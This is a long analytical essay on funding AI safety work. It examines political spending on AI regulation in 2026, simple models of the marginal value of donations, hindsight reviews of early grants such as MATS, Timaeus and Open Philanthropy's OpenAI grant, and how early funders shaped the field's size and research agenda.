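| Election cycle to 6 November 2026 | $27.9 million | $44.4 million | Super PAC spending on elections, with AI populists on the safety side |

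The $140 million comes from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The safety side's total combines the figure in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), published on 30 June, with a second gift of $20 million that Anthropic made in July. The election figures come from Gage. Stan cites a different tracker, which puts both sides' spending at $79 million across 68 seats.

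The fundraising claims are less reliable than the filings. The tracking project Citation Needed counted $75.8 million raised by Leading the Future's three super PACs by about July, just over half of what the network had claimed in April. The rest may be pledges or money held by the network's affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI. Another group close to the Trump administration had promised $100 million, but Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no sign of it in the most contested primaries.

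Some totals also combine money from supporters and opponents of regulation. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms. That total includes Anthropic's money, so it isn't the amount that opponents of regulation have to spend.

Political money can have an effect before anyone spends it. In spring 2026, Transformer found that Anthropic had barred the first $20 million it donated from being used to influence federal elections. Newspapers had assumed for months that the money would pay for campaign advertising. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* argues that this mistake made Public First look like a credible counterweight and may have attracted other donors. Leading the Future's $100 million presumably also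 had an effect before it was spent, as a threat. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less now that they have seen the industry lose, which would help safety advocates more than any of the individual seats.

### Whether attention makes influence more expensive

The shareholders' essay gives two reasons to expect V to fall as AI becomes a bigger political issue. First, opponents get richer and spend more, so each safety dollar competes with more opposing money. Second, once AI affects how people vote, politicians have to follow public opinion, which leaves less for donors to influence.

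A model that economists often use for political contests can test the argument about opponents. Suppose safety advocates spend S, their opponents spend O, and each side's influence is its share of the total. One more dollar for safety then adds

O / (S + O)²

In 2025, safety spending (S) was $10 million and opposing industry spending (O) was $100 million. If S rises to $100 million and O to $140 million, the value of the next political dollar (V) falls by 71%. Other safety donors account for far more of this fall than the industry does. The increase in S alone would have lowered V by 70%, and the increase in O alone would have lowered it by 25%.

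More opposing money lowers V only when the opponents are outspending the safety side. When the safety side spends more, as it did on the 2026 elections, more opposing money makes each safety dollar slightly more valuable because it makes the outcome closer. If the industry had spent twice as much on these elections, V would have been about 4% higher. The model leaves out the possibility that one side is wrong about how to win votes, which Bores's defeat and the industry's losses both suggest can happen.

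The argument about voters is harder to quantify. It seems right that money matters less when people care about an issue, as the data centre votes illustrate. But public opinion currently leans towards regulation. When Anthropic explained its first gift, it cited a poll in which 69% of Americans said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, and Public First's leader, Brad Carson, has said that his side needs less money because the public agrees with it. Rising attention could therefore improve AI policy while lowering V, in which case a donor should look for somewhere else to give.

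Most voters also have no view on which models the government should test or whether a federal law should override SB 53, and those details determine how much a law reduces risk. Public attention probably lowers the value of campaign advertising much more than the value of bill drafting and expert advice. It may even make drafting and advice more valuable, because legislators who feel they have to act need help deciding what to do.

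The claim that windows make later dollars better must be weighed against these effects. Suppose voters' greater weight halves what money can do, and the growth in spending alone cuts V to 29% of its 2025 level. A dollar in early 2027 then does as much good as a dollar in 2025 only if the window makes political work about seven times as productive. That is possible. A testing law that had perhaps a 5% chance of passing in 2025 might have a 40% chance now. This eightfold increase would leave V about 20% higher than in 2025. If the chance has risen only to 15%, V has fallen by more than half. These percentages are guesses, but they show that a donor who waits for a window doesn't necessarily do more good than one who gave earlier.

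The comparison also leaves out what a 2025 donation achieves after 2025. Money that went to Encode or to Wiener's allies that year helped to pass SB 53, and the same people can now work on a federal bill. The shareholders' essay similarly argues that the Civil Rights Act of 1957, though weak, prepared the way for the much stronger laws of 1964 and 1965. For a donor in 2025, the 2027 window was a reason to give early to groups that would last and to save only the money meant for advertising and extra lobbyists.

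### Research money and advocacy money

In spring 2026 some people in effective altruism began arguing that individual donors should switch from research to lobbying, because 501(c)(3) research had plenty of money while 501(c)(4) advocacy was still badly short of it. There are legal reasons for such a gap.

Good Ventures is a private foundation, so it can't pay for election campaigns and can do very little to support lobbying. Money in donor-advised funds can't pay for election campaigns either. Press reports named Dustin Moskovitz as a possible backer of Public First, but his representative told Gizmodo that neither he nor his philanthropic organisations were funding it.

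Anthropic's planned Public Benefit Fund has a similar restriction and will use none of its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving in any country. Anthropic chose this restriction, even though it made the fund an ordinary company rather than a 501(c)(3) to allow different forms of giving. Under Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board can add 2% of the company's shares to the original 5% each time the company's value rises by half. The fund could therefore add a lot of money to research but none to advocacy.

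But advocacy is much less short of money than it was. The safety side had $10 million a year in 2025, and now one 501(c)(4) group and its PACs have raised more than $100 million. That is about a tenth of Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2026, but advocacy funding has grown much faster. The estimate of a severe shortage was probably right in 2025 but no longer describes the whole sector.

The new money isn't spread evenly. Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million that can't be spent on elections. US tax rules also stop a 501(c)(4) like Public First Action from making election work its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean less than half of its spending can go to elections. The group can still pay for ads that praise a congressman's support for AI safeguards and ask people to call him, as it did in New Jersey, because those ads include no instructions on how to vote.

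Company money also comes with the company's priorities. With its second gift, Anthropic set out policy aims that include tighter export controls on advanced chips, which many safety advocates support but few would put first. A group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI is unlikely to get money from a company that develops it. Public First has also lost credibility by keeping its donors hidden. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* argues that this makes the group's criticism of the industry's secrecy much weaker.

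The research half of the claim is also too broad, since some established groups could still use more money and early-career researchers compete for small grants. A donor who moves $25,000 from an unfunded researcher to a network that has just raised $100 million may do less good. Switching is easiest to justify when the money goes to independent 501(c)(4) groups that write bills and lobby for them, but the gift would still have to do enough extra good to make up for the lost tax deduction.

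Individuals at AI companies could close the rest of the gap. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups that supported him, while OpenAI's president was paying for the campaign against him. Employees of AI companies can give to any kind of group, and many at Anthropic will be able to sell most of their shares for the first time in spring 2027. If Hashim is right about the timetable, Congress may have written most of its AI bill by then, so someone who can give to an established lobbying group this winter has an advantage over much richer donors who can't.

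## Reviews of early grants in hindsight

Old grants are another kind of evidence about V, because enough time has passed to see their results. If grants from 2018 did far more good per dollar than grants from 2024, later donors have probably missed the best opportunities, but if the early grants mostly failed, donors who waited lost little.

A reliable review of early grants has to start from a full list of them. Suppose a fund makes fifty grants of $50,000. Three of them each do as much good as $1 million spent elsewhere, and the other 47 do nothing. Counting only the three winners gives a return of 20 to 1, but the return for the whole fund is 1.2 to 1. The funder should also have written down in advance what would count as success, because almost every project will have produced something by the time it is reviewed. Finally, the reviewer has to estimate each grant's counterfactual impact,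 meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. A grant to an excellent group achieved very little if another funder would have given the same amount a week later.

The public reviews of AI safety grants all fall short on at least one of these.

### The Long-Term Future Fund in 2018 and 2019

The most complete list is in Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), which covers the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. By then, grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere left out five grants totaling $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest and sorted the other 23 by how they had turned out.

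| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations, which is 48% of the total and 65% of the 17 that Sempere could judge. If he had been able to judge all 28 grants in the two rounds, the share could have been anywhere from 39% to 79%.

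The range is so wide because he worked quickly and mostly alone. He searched Google and two online forums for each grantee, aiming for 80% of the value in 20% of the time. At first he took finding nothing online as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he learned of work that was unpublished or hard to find. The six grants with unclear results were also larger than the rest, averaging $48,000 compared with $30,000, so they made up more than a third of the money.

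Sempere's two published examples show how much judgement the categories involve. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos had been getting about 20,000 views each, and the nine he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at around seven cents a view and rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that its real value depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or wider social change. A community centre in Moscow received $50,000, and its organiser said the grant kept it open until 2020, after which it supported itself. Sempere rated that grant as successful as expected, relying largely on the organiser's account.

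The ratings compare each grant with the hopes for it, so they can't show how much good the fund did per dollar. A modest workshop that went ahead as planned counts as much as a video channel that reached a million viewers. A fund with one enormous success and 22 failures might have done far more good than this one. Sempere found the success rate a little disappointing but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk.

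Nobody has published a comparable review of the fund's later rounds. That rules out the comparison that would matter most here.

### MATS

MATS is the success that AI safety grantmakers mention most often. In a passage that Hazell quotes, Berger dates the first $250,000 to 2019, when some people at a Stanford student initiative wanted a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. That date is doubtful, because according to Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*, the $1,008,127 for the second cohort followed support in November 2021. The first cohort ran that winter. If the seed money came in 2021, the funder had seen enough to offer four times as much within about a year.

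The programme has since trained 446 fellows, who have co-authored more than 150 papers, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. MATS reports in another announcement that 80% of fellows who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security and that 10% have co-founded startups in the field that are still active. Alumni founded or co-founded Apollo Research, Timaeus and Theorem.

Figures like the 80% depend heavily on who replies. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports an earlier survey in which 78% of respondents were working on alignment, but only 46% of alumni had responded. The share among all alumni could therefore have been anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did.

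It is also unclear what the fellows would have done without MATS. In *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, where fellows could choose more than one answer, 50% said they might have spent the summer doing independent research, 46% studying on their own and 41% working at a technology company. Many would therefore have stayed close to the field, at least for that summer. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 10% of alumni said the programme brought forward a publication by more than six months, and another 14% by one to six months.

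Those are modest effects, but founders report much larger ones. Marius Hobbhahn started Apollo Research after a MATS fellowship in early 2023, and says Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS." If he is right, a few people like him could account for most of the programme's value, and survey averages would not show this.

Hobbhahn also credits a personal grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which removed his worries about money, and the donors who provided Apollo's starting capital. If all three were necessary, each funder can truthfully say that Apollo wouldn't exist without its money, and a reviewer who adds up these claims will count Apollo three times. One solution, the Shapley value, would give each funder a third of the credit. That works for judging a field's total spending, but it can mislead a donor deciding whether to give. If the other two funders are certain to pay, the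 third donor's grant determines whether Apollo exists.

MATS received its early grants through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that got some of its first money from the Long-Term Future Fund. In the fund's write-up, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI)* (2017), the grantmaker explains that he gave all the money the fund then had. He also says he hadn't looked much into whether someone else would have paid, and there is now no way to find out.

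A delay can matter a lot even if somebody else would eventually have funded MATS. If the programme had started a year later and grown in the same way, the field would now be missing the latest year's intake of around 200 people (two cohorts of 100), not just the five fellows of the first cohort. The loss would be smaller if interest in AI after ChatGPT had let a younger programme grow faster and catch up.

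### What brought people into the field

Surveys of people already working on AI safety do not rely on one programme's alumni. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal (2026) describes two surveys that her team at Coefficient Giving ran in 2020 and 2023. The team funds training programmes, student groups, events and other ways of bringing people into the field. In 2023 it asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. University groups appeared on 25% of the lists, 80,000 Hours on 20%, effective altruism conferences on 12% and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, on 11%. Only 2% mentioned MATS, which was still small in the years the survey mainly covers.

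Overall, 60% of respondents named something that Bergal's team was funding. She warns that the figure may be too high, because her team ran the survey and found some of the respondents through organisations that do this kind of work. Respondents may have had the funder in mind when they answered.

The sample also leaves out people who went to a university group and then chose another career. The survey can therefore show that many people in the field came through such groups, but not how many students a donor has to reach to gain one researcher. An important influence also may not have been a necessary one. If half of the 25% of respondents who named a university group would have found the field some other way, the groups made the difference for about 12% of respondents.

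Even so, the result would remain strong after a large correction. Student groups cost little compared with research organisations, and if they made the difference for even one in twenty of these people, the early money spent on them was probably very well spent. Bergal advises against assuming that the same programmes have equally large effects today.

### First money for Timaeus and ChinaTalk

The best-documented small grants are Manifund's. Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* looks back at several, including the $143,200 that four regrantors gave in 2023 to the people who went on to found Timaeus. The regrantors wanted to find out whether developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside an AI model during training, was worth pursuing. This gave the grant a fairly clear standard for success, which did not require major results. Richardson thinks the research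 direction proved worth pursuing, because the team and its collaborators have published several papers and seem to have confirmed their main idea about sudden changes during training.

Jesse Hoogland, who led the project, says the money let the team start months earlier. He also thinks public backing from well-known researchers helped the team win later grants, including $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have got that money anyway.

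The chance that Timaeus would never have started without the grant could matter more than the months of delay. Suppose that without the grant, Timaeus had an 80% chance of starting six months later and a 20% chance of never starting. Suppose also that with the grant, it works steadily from mid-2023 until the start of 2030. The grant then added 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 6.5 = 1.7 years of the group's work in expectation, over three times as much as if the six-month delay had been certain. Hoogland can say how long he would have had to wait for money, but nobody knows how likely the team was to give up.

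ChinaTalk is a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. Two people were running it part-time on $35,000 a year when two regrantors gave it a total of $37,000 in 2023 and 2024. Its Substack audience has since grown from 26,000 to 51,000, and its team to six. It was covering the Chinese AI company DeepSeek well before January 2025, when DeepSeek's progress surprised most Western observers.

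Interest in Chinese AI grew enormously over the same period, so the grant can't be credited with all those subscribers. There is better evidence of counterfactual impact from the time of the grant, when Joel Becker, one of the regrantors, wrote that philanthropists avoided China because they lacked expertise and feared the politics, and that advertisers could be nervous too. He therefore had a specific reason to think nobody else was about to pay.

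Richardson had recently joined Manifund and was inviting donors to fund the next round, and he calls his judgements low-confidence. His account may be most convincing on the least impressive grant, $9,000 towards an updated overview of AI safety research. The new edition got about half as many upvotes as the previous one, a planned version for policymakers never appeared, and one of the two regrantors who funded it thinks less of the grant than Richardson does.

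### The OpenAI grant

People disagree about whether the most important early grant did good or harm. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, more than three times what the whole field is thought to have spent in 2017. In return, Open Philanthropy got a seat on OpenAI's board for a few years.

Remmelt (2023) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research answered that the grant to OpenAI was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made. He thought the board seat had made OpenAI easier to influence and led it to pay more attention to alignment, and that $30 million was a low price for that.

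Another commenter, Nick Laing, objected that Greenblatt had ignored the worst possible effect, speeding up a dangerous race. Laing thought the grant could have done more harm than good even if it contributed only 0.001% to that race. Greenblatt replied that making the race 0.001% faster would be an amazingly good trade for making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. But he thought the real acceleration was probably much larger. He guessed that people from effective altruism and similar circles working at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years. Most of them would have worked there without the grant, so it was responsible for only part of this. Laing said that if the estimate was close to right, the grant looked even worse to him.

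Even a small acceleration could reverse the verdict. Suppose each month of lost preparation raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and OpenAI's extra attention to alignment lowers it by 0.05 points. The grant then did net harm if it brought powerful AI forward by more than half a month, which is between 1.4% and 8% of the total acceleration in Greenblatt's range. Nobody can measure such a small share, so hindsight may never settle the argument.

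The verdict also depends on when people give it. In July 2023 one commenter thought the grant had already paid off, because OpenAI had just promised to spend a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far on alignment research over the next four years. Another pointed out that training compute was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power would be less than 0.1% of what it would have in 2027. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team in charge of the work.

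Karnofsky, who held the board seat, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that whether OpenAI had been bad for the world was "highly debatable". He stressed that the grant was largely meant to secure a part in OpenAI's early decisions. His overall verdict is garbled in the transcript a commenter quoted, but he seems to have meant that this was one of the better grants.

Whoever is right, only an early donor could have made this grant, because $30 million wouldn't get anyone a seat on OpenAI's board today. That supports the view that some of the most influential opportunities disappear. But influence can do harm as well as good, and a donor in 2017 had much less idea than a donor today of what OpenAI would become. In a tally of successes and failures, this would be one grant among hundreds, even though its effects could outweigh all the others combined.

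### Technical grants that came late

Databases don't list the grants a funder didn't make, so most reviews miss the harm done by waiting too long. Open Philanthropy's review of 2024 is a rare exception. It had committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research that year, and Berger wrote that "in retrospect, I think that rate of spending was too slow". Nobody on its staff was clearly responsible for information security, such as protecting AI models from theft, even though Open Philanthropy had recognised early that this work was important.

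Berger gave two reasons for the delay in technical grants. The funder had trouble hiring, and its search for a senior outsider to run the programme failed. It was also disappointed with the results of its earlier technical grants and slow to notice that better AI models had changed what such research could achieve.

Open Philanthropy reviewed its track record, but the record was a misleading guide to new grants because the opportunities had changed. In the earlier example of organisations A and B, waiting for evidence helps because B stays the same kind of organisation. Evidence about what technical grants achieved in 2018 was much less useful for deciding on technical grants in 2024.

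The two-period model gives a rough estimate of how much good was lost to the delay. Open Philanthropy's technical grants were 3.4 times as large in 2025 as in 2024. If returns are logarithmic and each year had its own, equally good opportunities, splitting the same money evenly would have added as much good as increasing one year's spending by 43%. In this model, the actual split was right only if the opportunities in 2025 were 3.4 times as good as those in 2024. They may well have been better, since Berger expected the returns to technical research to keep growing, but a 3.4-fold improvement is large for one year.

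The actual loss was probably somewhat smaller because other donors filled part of the gap. Coefficient Giving later wrote that it was glad the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been making technical grants before Coefficient Giving scaled up its own. Admissions like this are more believable than success stories because funders gain less from them, although this one did help explain why Open Philanthropy was about to spend much more.

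### Results that stay private

Confidentiality hides both successes and failures. Hazell writes that many of the most impressive successes he knows of are fairly sensitive and he can only ask readers to trust him. He suggests that people considering a career in grantmaking ask grantmakers for more evidence in private. Confidentiality probably affects policy work most, because an official who changed course after advice from a funded group may not want anyone to know.

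Sempere assessed each grant but shared his assessments only with some of the fund's managers, because he thought most grantees who failed had taken reasonable risks and that a bad public review could hurt them, especially if he was wrong. It isn't clear whether the public record makes early grants look better or worse than they were, but it gives too much weight to projects with publicly visible results, such as papers, subscribers and new organisations.

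### Early and later grants compared

Comparing grants by their visible successes unfairly favors early grants, because their successes have had longer to appear. Suppose every eventual success has a 20% chance of becoming visible each year. Then 20% of successes would be visible after one year and 67% after five. In a 2026 review, grants from 2021 would look more than three times as successful as equally good grants from 2025.

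The same problem appears in a survey that MATS sent to its alumni in the third quarter of 2025. Among the 20 respondents from the fourth and fifth cohorts, which started in 2023 and early 2024, 85% had published something since the programme and 90% had received funding. Among the 33 from the eighth cohort, which had only begun that summer, the figures were 36% and 21%. The survey was voluntary, and MATS warns that it attracted the more engaged and successful alumni.

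Mentors' ratings are a fairer test because mentors rate every cohort at about the same stage. MATS (2026) found that average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth cohort to the ninth, so the average fellow doesn't seem to have got worse. But the ratings mostly reflect a single overall impression, and mentors may judge fellows against others in the same cohort, which would hide any change in the general standard. Average ratings also don't measure how good the last few people admitted were, which is what matters for V.

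The remaining evidence is what grantmakers remember. In 2021 Bergal split her time between technical grants and grants for bringing people into the field. She moved full-time to the team making the second kind, partly because she thought it was having several times as much impact, perhaps ten times. She now thinks the opportunities in technical research are significantly better than they were then. Open Philanthropy as a whole had similar experiences. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, recall that when it began in 2015, there weren't many obvious ways to make advanced AI go better, so it paid for academic research, new institutions and training. In 2024, by contrast, it spent about $25 million on benchmarks for AI agents, and by early 2025 governments and AI companies were already using some of them to measure dangerous abilities.

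These accounts fit Ord's advice to build the field first and leave more of the direct research for later. They suggest V for technical research rose between about 2018 and 2024, while grants to bring people into the field did well from the start. But the same people chose the grants and judged the results, and Bergal was writing to persuade more people to do her kind of work.

### Recognising winners at the time

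Early success stories help a donor only if someone could have identified the successful grantees in advance. Berger says many of his organisation's most important grantees "didn't start off looking that way at all." Other successes were easier to predict. Evan Hubinger had mentored Hoogland at MATS before helping to fund what became Timaeus, and ChinaTalk already had a body of work. Sempere likewise found that people who had done similar work before did significantly better with their grants, but he pointed out that relying on past work means people have to work unpaid before anyone will fund them.

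Forecasts that grantmakers write down beforehand are a better test than memory. Open Philanthropy's staff often add them to their grant recommendations, for example a 70% chance that a grantee will have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed 743 forecasts that staff had marked true or false, out of 2,850 made across all the funder's causes. (GiveWell has since collected its own, and had results for 198 of the 660 forecasts it made between 2021 and 2023.)

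Prieto used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217. They were mostly well calibrated, meaning that things they gave a 60% chance happened about 60% of the time. Their forecasts above 90% came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of those.

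The staff were much weaker at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Prieto measures this as resolution, which here can range from 0 to 0.25, and the staff scored 0.037. They would have scored about the same by sorting events into two equal piles, where 69% of one pile and 31% of the other came true. This is better than guessing, but roughly as unreliable as the weaker kinds of evidence in the earlier example of A and B.

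Even this result may overstate how well the staff forecast, because they usually scored their own forecasts and hadn't yet scored many that were due. But they made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes and could probably have done better with more effort. Many forecasts were also about milestones such as hiring, and a grantee can reach them all without making AI any safer.

Picking individuals seems about as hard. Around 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort of MATS, which made about 120 offers. In three earlier cohorts, MATS found that application information explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. A coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them. Applications probably separate strong candidates from weak ones better than this implies, because only people who got in received ratings.

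Weak predictions can still be very useful when there are many candidates. If applications explain a quarter of the variation in ability among all applicants, and ability follows a bell curve, the applicants with the top 5% of applications will be about one standard deviation better than average. A funder that chooses from this group is more likely to fund someone who starts the next Apollo, even though it can't tell which grantee that will be.

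A small early grant can be worth making even if it will probably fail. Suppose a grantmaker thought the first MATS proposal had a 10% chance of doing as much good as $10 million spent elsewhere, and would otherwise achieve nothing. The grant's expected value would then be $1 million, four times its cost. A donor who waited for proof would have found Open Philanthropy already paying $1 million for the second cohort.

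## Whether early money sets a field's size and direction

An early grant can have effects that outlast the work it funds. It may make the field larger, because the people it brings in recruit and train others, and it may influence what those people work on. Arguments for giving early often fail to separate these effects, but later money can probably enlarge a field more easily than it can change the field's direction.

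### Growth and catching up

According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the number of people working full-time on AI safety grew from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or 40% a year. Part of that increase probably comes from better counting, because the newer list includes more organisations. Trends fitted to the years since 2010 give annual growth of 21% for technical staff and about 30% for everyone else. Those trends are also rough, because they assume every organisation has always had its current number of staff.

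If a donor starts a group of ten people today and it grows by 40% a year, it will have about 27 people after three years. If the donor waits three years instead, the result depends on how fast the later group can grow.

| Start | Staff after three years | Staff after six years | Staff-years of work in six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now, growing 40% a year | 27 | 75 | 163 |
| In three years, growing 40% a year | 10 | 27 | 44 |
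| In three years, doubling every year | 10 | 80 | 70 |
| In three years, at full size | 27 | 75 | 120 |

By the end of year six, a late group that grows at the same pace has done about a quarter as much work as the early group. A late group that doubles every year is larger than the early group by then, but has done less than half as much work. If a donor who waits can fund 27 hires at once, starting early adds only the 44 staff-years of the first three years, and the donor who waited still has the money those would have cost.

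The early donor also doesn't pay for most of the growth. At the $600,000 per person in the earlier budget for a research group, the first year costs $6 million and all six years cost $98 million. If other funders would have spent the remaining $92 million on equally good work anyway, the first donor can take credit for only the first year's ten staff-years. But if that money would have gone unspent because there was no one to hire, the first donor made the later spending possible and deserves much more of the credit. Early growth is therefore most valuable when funding is about to become plentiful but few organisations will be able to use it.

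Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, gives a formula for movements whose eventual size is fixed. An early push then only brings the growth forward, and its benefit is

(eventual size − current size) × time gained

In his example, a movement of 10,000 people gains 10 a day and will level off at 100,000. Ten extra recruits put it one day ahead, which is worth 90,000 person-days, or about 25 years of work per recruit. If the movement levels off at 20,000 instead, each recruit is worth only 2.5 years.

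AI safety may face a deadline before the field stops growing, in which case its size at the deadline matters instead of its eventual size. If a field of 1,100 people grows by 25% a year and new people bring in others at the field's average rate, one extra person today adds about 6.5 person-years of work by a deadline four years away (2030) and 37 by one ten years away (2036). Without that recruitment, they would add 4 and 10. Compounding therefore adds about 60% to the benefit by 2030 and nearly quadruples it by 2036. Cotton-Barratt later added that larger movements spend more effort on coordination, so doubling a movement's size may produce much less than double the value.

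### What two years are worth

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving claimed that money is worth more today than in two years because organisations need calendar time, but it did not say how much more. At 8% interest, a dollar grows to $1.17 in two years, so the claim favours giving now only if the good done per dollar falls by more than 14% over that period.

In the example above, starting two years late and growing at the same pace cuts the work done in six years from 163 staff-years to 71, a fall of 56%. That is far more than 14%, but it measures a loss per dollar only if the unspent money has no other good use. Coefficient expects a wave of new philanthropy, which would make it more likely that the unspent money has no other good use, but says it doesn't know how much money will come or when. If the wave is small, organisations that expanded to prepare for it may have to shrink.

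Organisations may also be able to use the two years without having all the cash. Once a group has a firm promise of funding, it can recruit a director and plan to triple in size, even if most of the money arrives later. Someone whose AI company shares are locked up until next spring could make such a promise now. It would have to be binding, because few people will leave a good job if the donor can still back out.

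Resolution is the best test of whether late funding can make up for a lack of early funding. It plans to grow to between 40 and 80 staff within two years, which is much faster than 40% a year. But it got part of its team by merging with Timaeus and doesn't plan to train beginners, so it depends on people whom other groups have spent years training. One organisation can catch up by hiring from the rest of the field, but the field as a whole can grow only by training more people or attracting them from elsewhere.

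Coefficient is trying the second route with Project Tailwind, which looks for people who could found ambitious safety organisations. Coefficient thinks many staff at the leading AI companies could do more good by founding one. If experienced outsiders can start good organisations within months, waiting harms the field less than the table suggests.

### The people early donors backed

In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace much of the field's vocabulary and culture to two organisations with small budgets. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 with support from a few private donors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford a few years later. The two organisations produced most of the early influential work on AI risk, and researchers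 still use terms they promoted, such as "alignment" and "corrigibility" (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down).

The early research plans of the Singularity Institute, Bostrom and Ord would have been a poor guide to their influence. Later technical research built little on the Singularity Institute's first papers, apart from some work on decision theory, but the institute's writing and summer fellowships persuaded people to make careers in the field. Bostrom spent more than a decade building an academic reputation before his book *Superintelligence* made AI risk widely known in 2014. Ord was working at Bostrom's institute when he helped start Giving What We Can, one of the organisations from which effective altruism grew.

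GiveWell's effect on AI safety was even harder to predict. Its informal assessment of the Singularity Institute in 2012 was negative, but its staff later created Open Philanthropy. As a result, GiveWell's early supporters helped AI safety more than most people who were trying to help it.

These stories are subject to survivorship bias, since nobody tells the history of the small groups that closed. They also don't show that the ideas needed this money, because other people might have raised the same worries in different words once AI began to improve quickly. Still, they suggest that a donor who wants to influence a young field should consider whom a grant will bring in and what platform it will give them, as well as the planned research.

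### How funders choose the agenda

Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants show how much a single call for proposals can influence what gets funded. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, published that October, found $28 million of technical safety grants so far that year, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. Most of those grants were related to one call for proposals on benchmarks for language models. Technical grants outside evaluations and benchmarks fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023, and were projected to fall to $10.8 million in 2024.

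The analysis took a few hours, classified most grants by their names, and left out training grants that the funder listed elsewhere. By Open Philanthropy's later figures, benchmarks for AI agents made up about $25 million of the year's $46 million in technical grants, or 54%. Even so, a researcher looking for money that year had a strong reason to propose a benchmark. One concern in the analysis is that benchmarks will show people when dangerous systems appear but do nothing to stop them.

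The agenda changed again within months. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) invited work on systems that might pursue goals nobody gave them, and Open Philanthropy more than tripled its technical grants that year.

Funders also shape agendas indirectly. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an academic study of the community, examines how its ideas spread through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Training programmes also influence what people research, because fellows usually learn whatever their mentors work on. Open Philanthropy reports in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that graduates of programmes it funds have contributed to interpretability, evaluations and research on loss of control.

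A field's early habits can last longer than its early research topics. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the movements behind the field were led largely by academics and individual technology workers, and that their culture still rewards original research more than building organisations. If so, the field is short of founders today partly because of whom it admired when it was small. Its politics may also have been shaped by its early culture. Campos and Schiff describe an elite-led movement that sought influence inside companies and government long before some of its members turned to public protest.

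Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that a small, close-knit group of donors pays for much of the training and field-building, and that a few ideas can come to dominate as a result. (Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder.) The article's main example is mechanistic interpretability, the study of AI models' inner workings. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called the recent enthusiasm for it "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and like-minded grantmakers. Anthropic and these grantmakers may therefore have set this direction together, which would make donors only partly responsible for it.

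### Applicants just above and below the line

Histories can't show what would have happened without the early money. Studies of science funding come closer, because some compare people who won a grant with very similar people who didn't.

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied a Dutch programme that gives recent PhDs up to €250,000. The Matthew effect is the tendency for people who have succeeded to succeed again. The programme ranks its applicants and funds everyone above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off are nearly equal in quality, so luck largely decides which of them get funded.

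Of those who narrowly won, 26% later won a larger mid-career grant, compared with 10% of those who narrowly lost. After eight years, the winners had received more than twice as much in later grants as the losers, a difference of about €180,000, not counting the first award. By 2018, 28% of the winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the losers. But Bol and colleagues found no sign that winning the first grant increased publications or citations.

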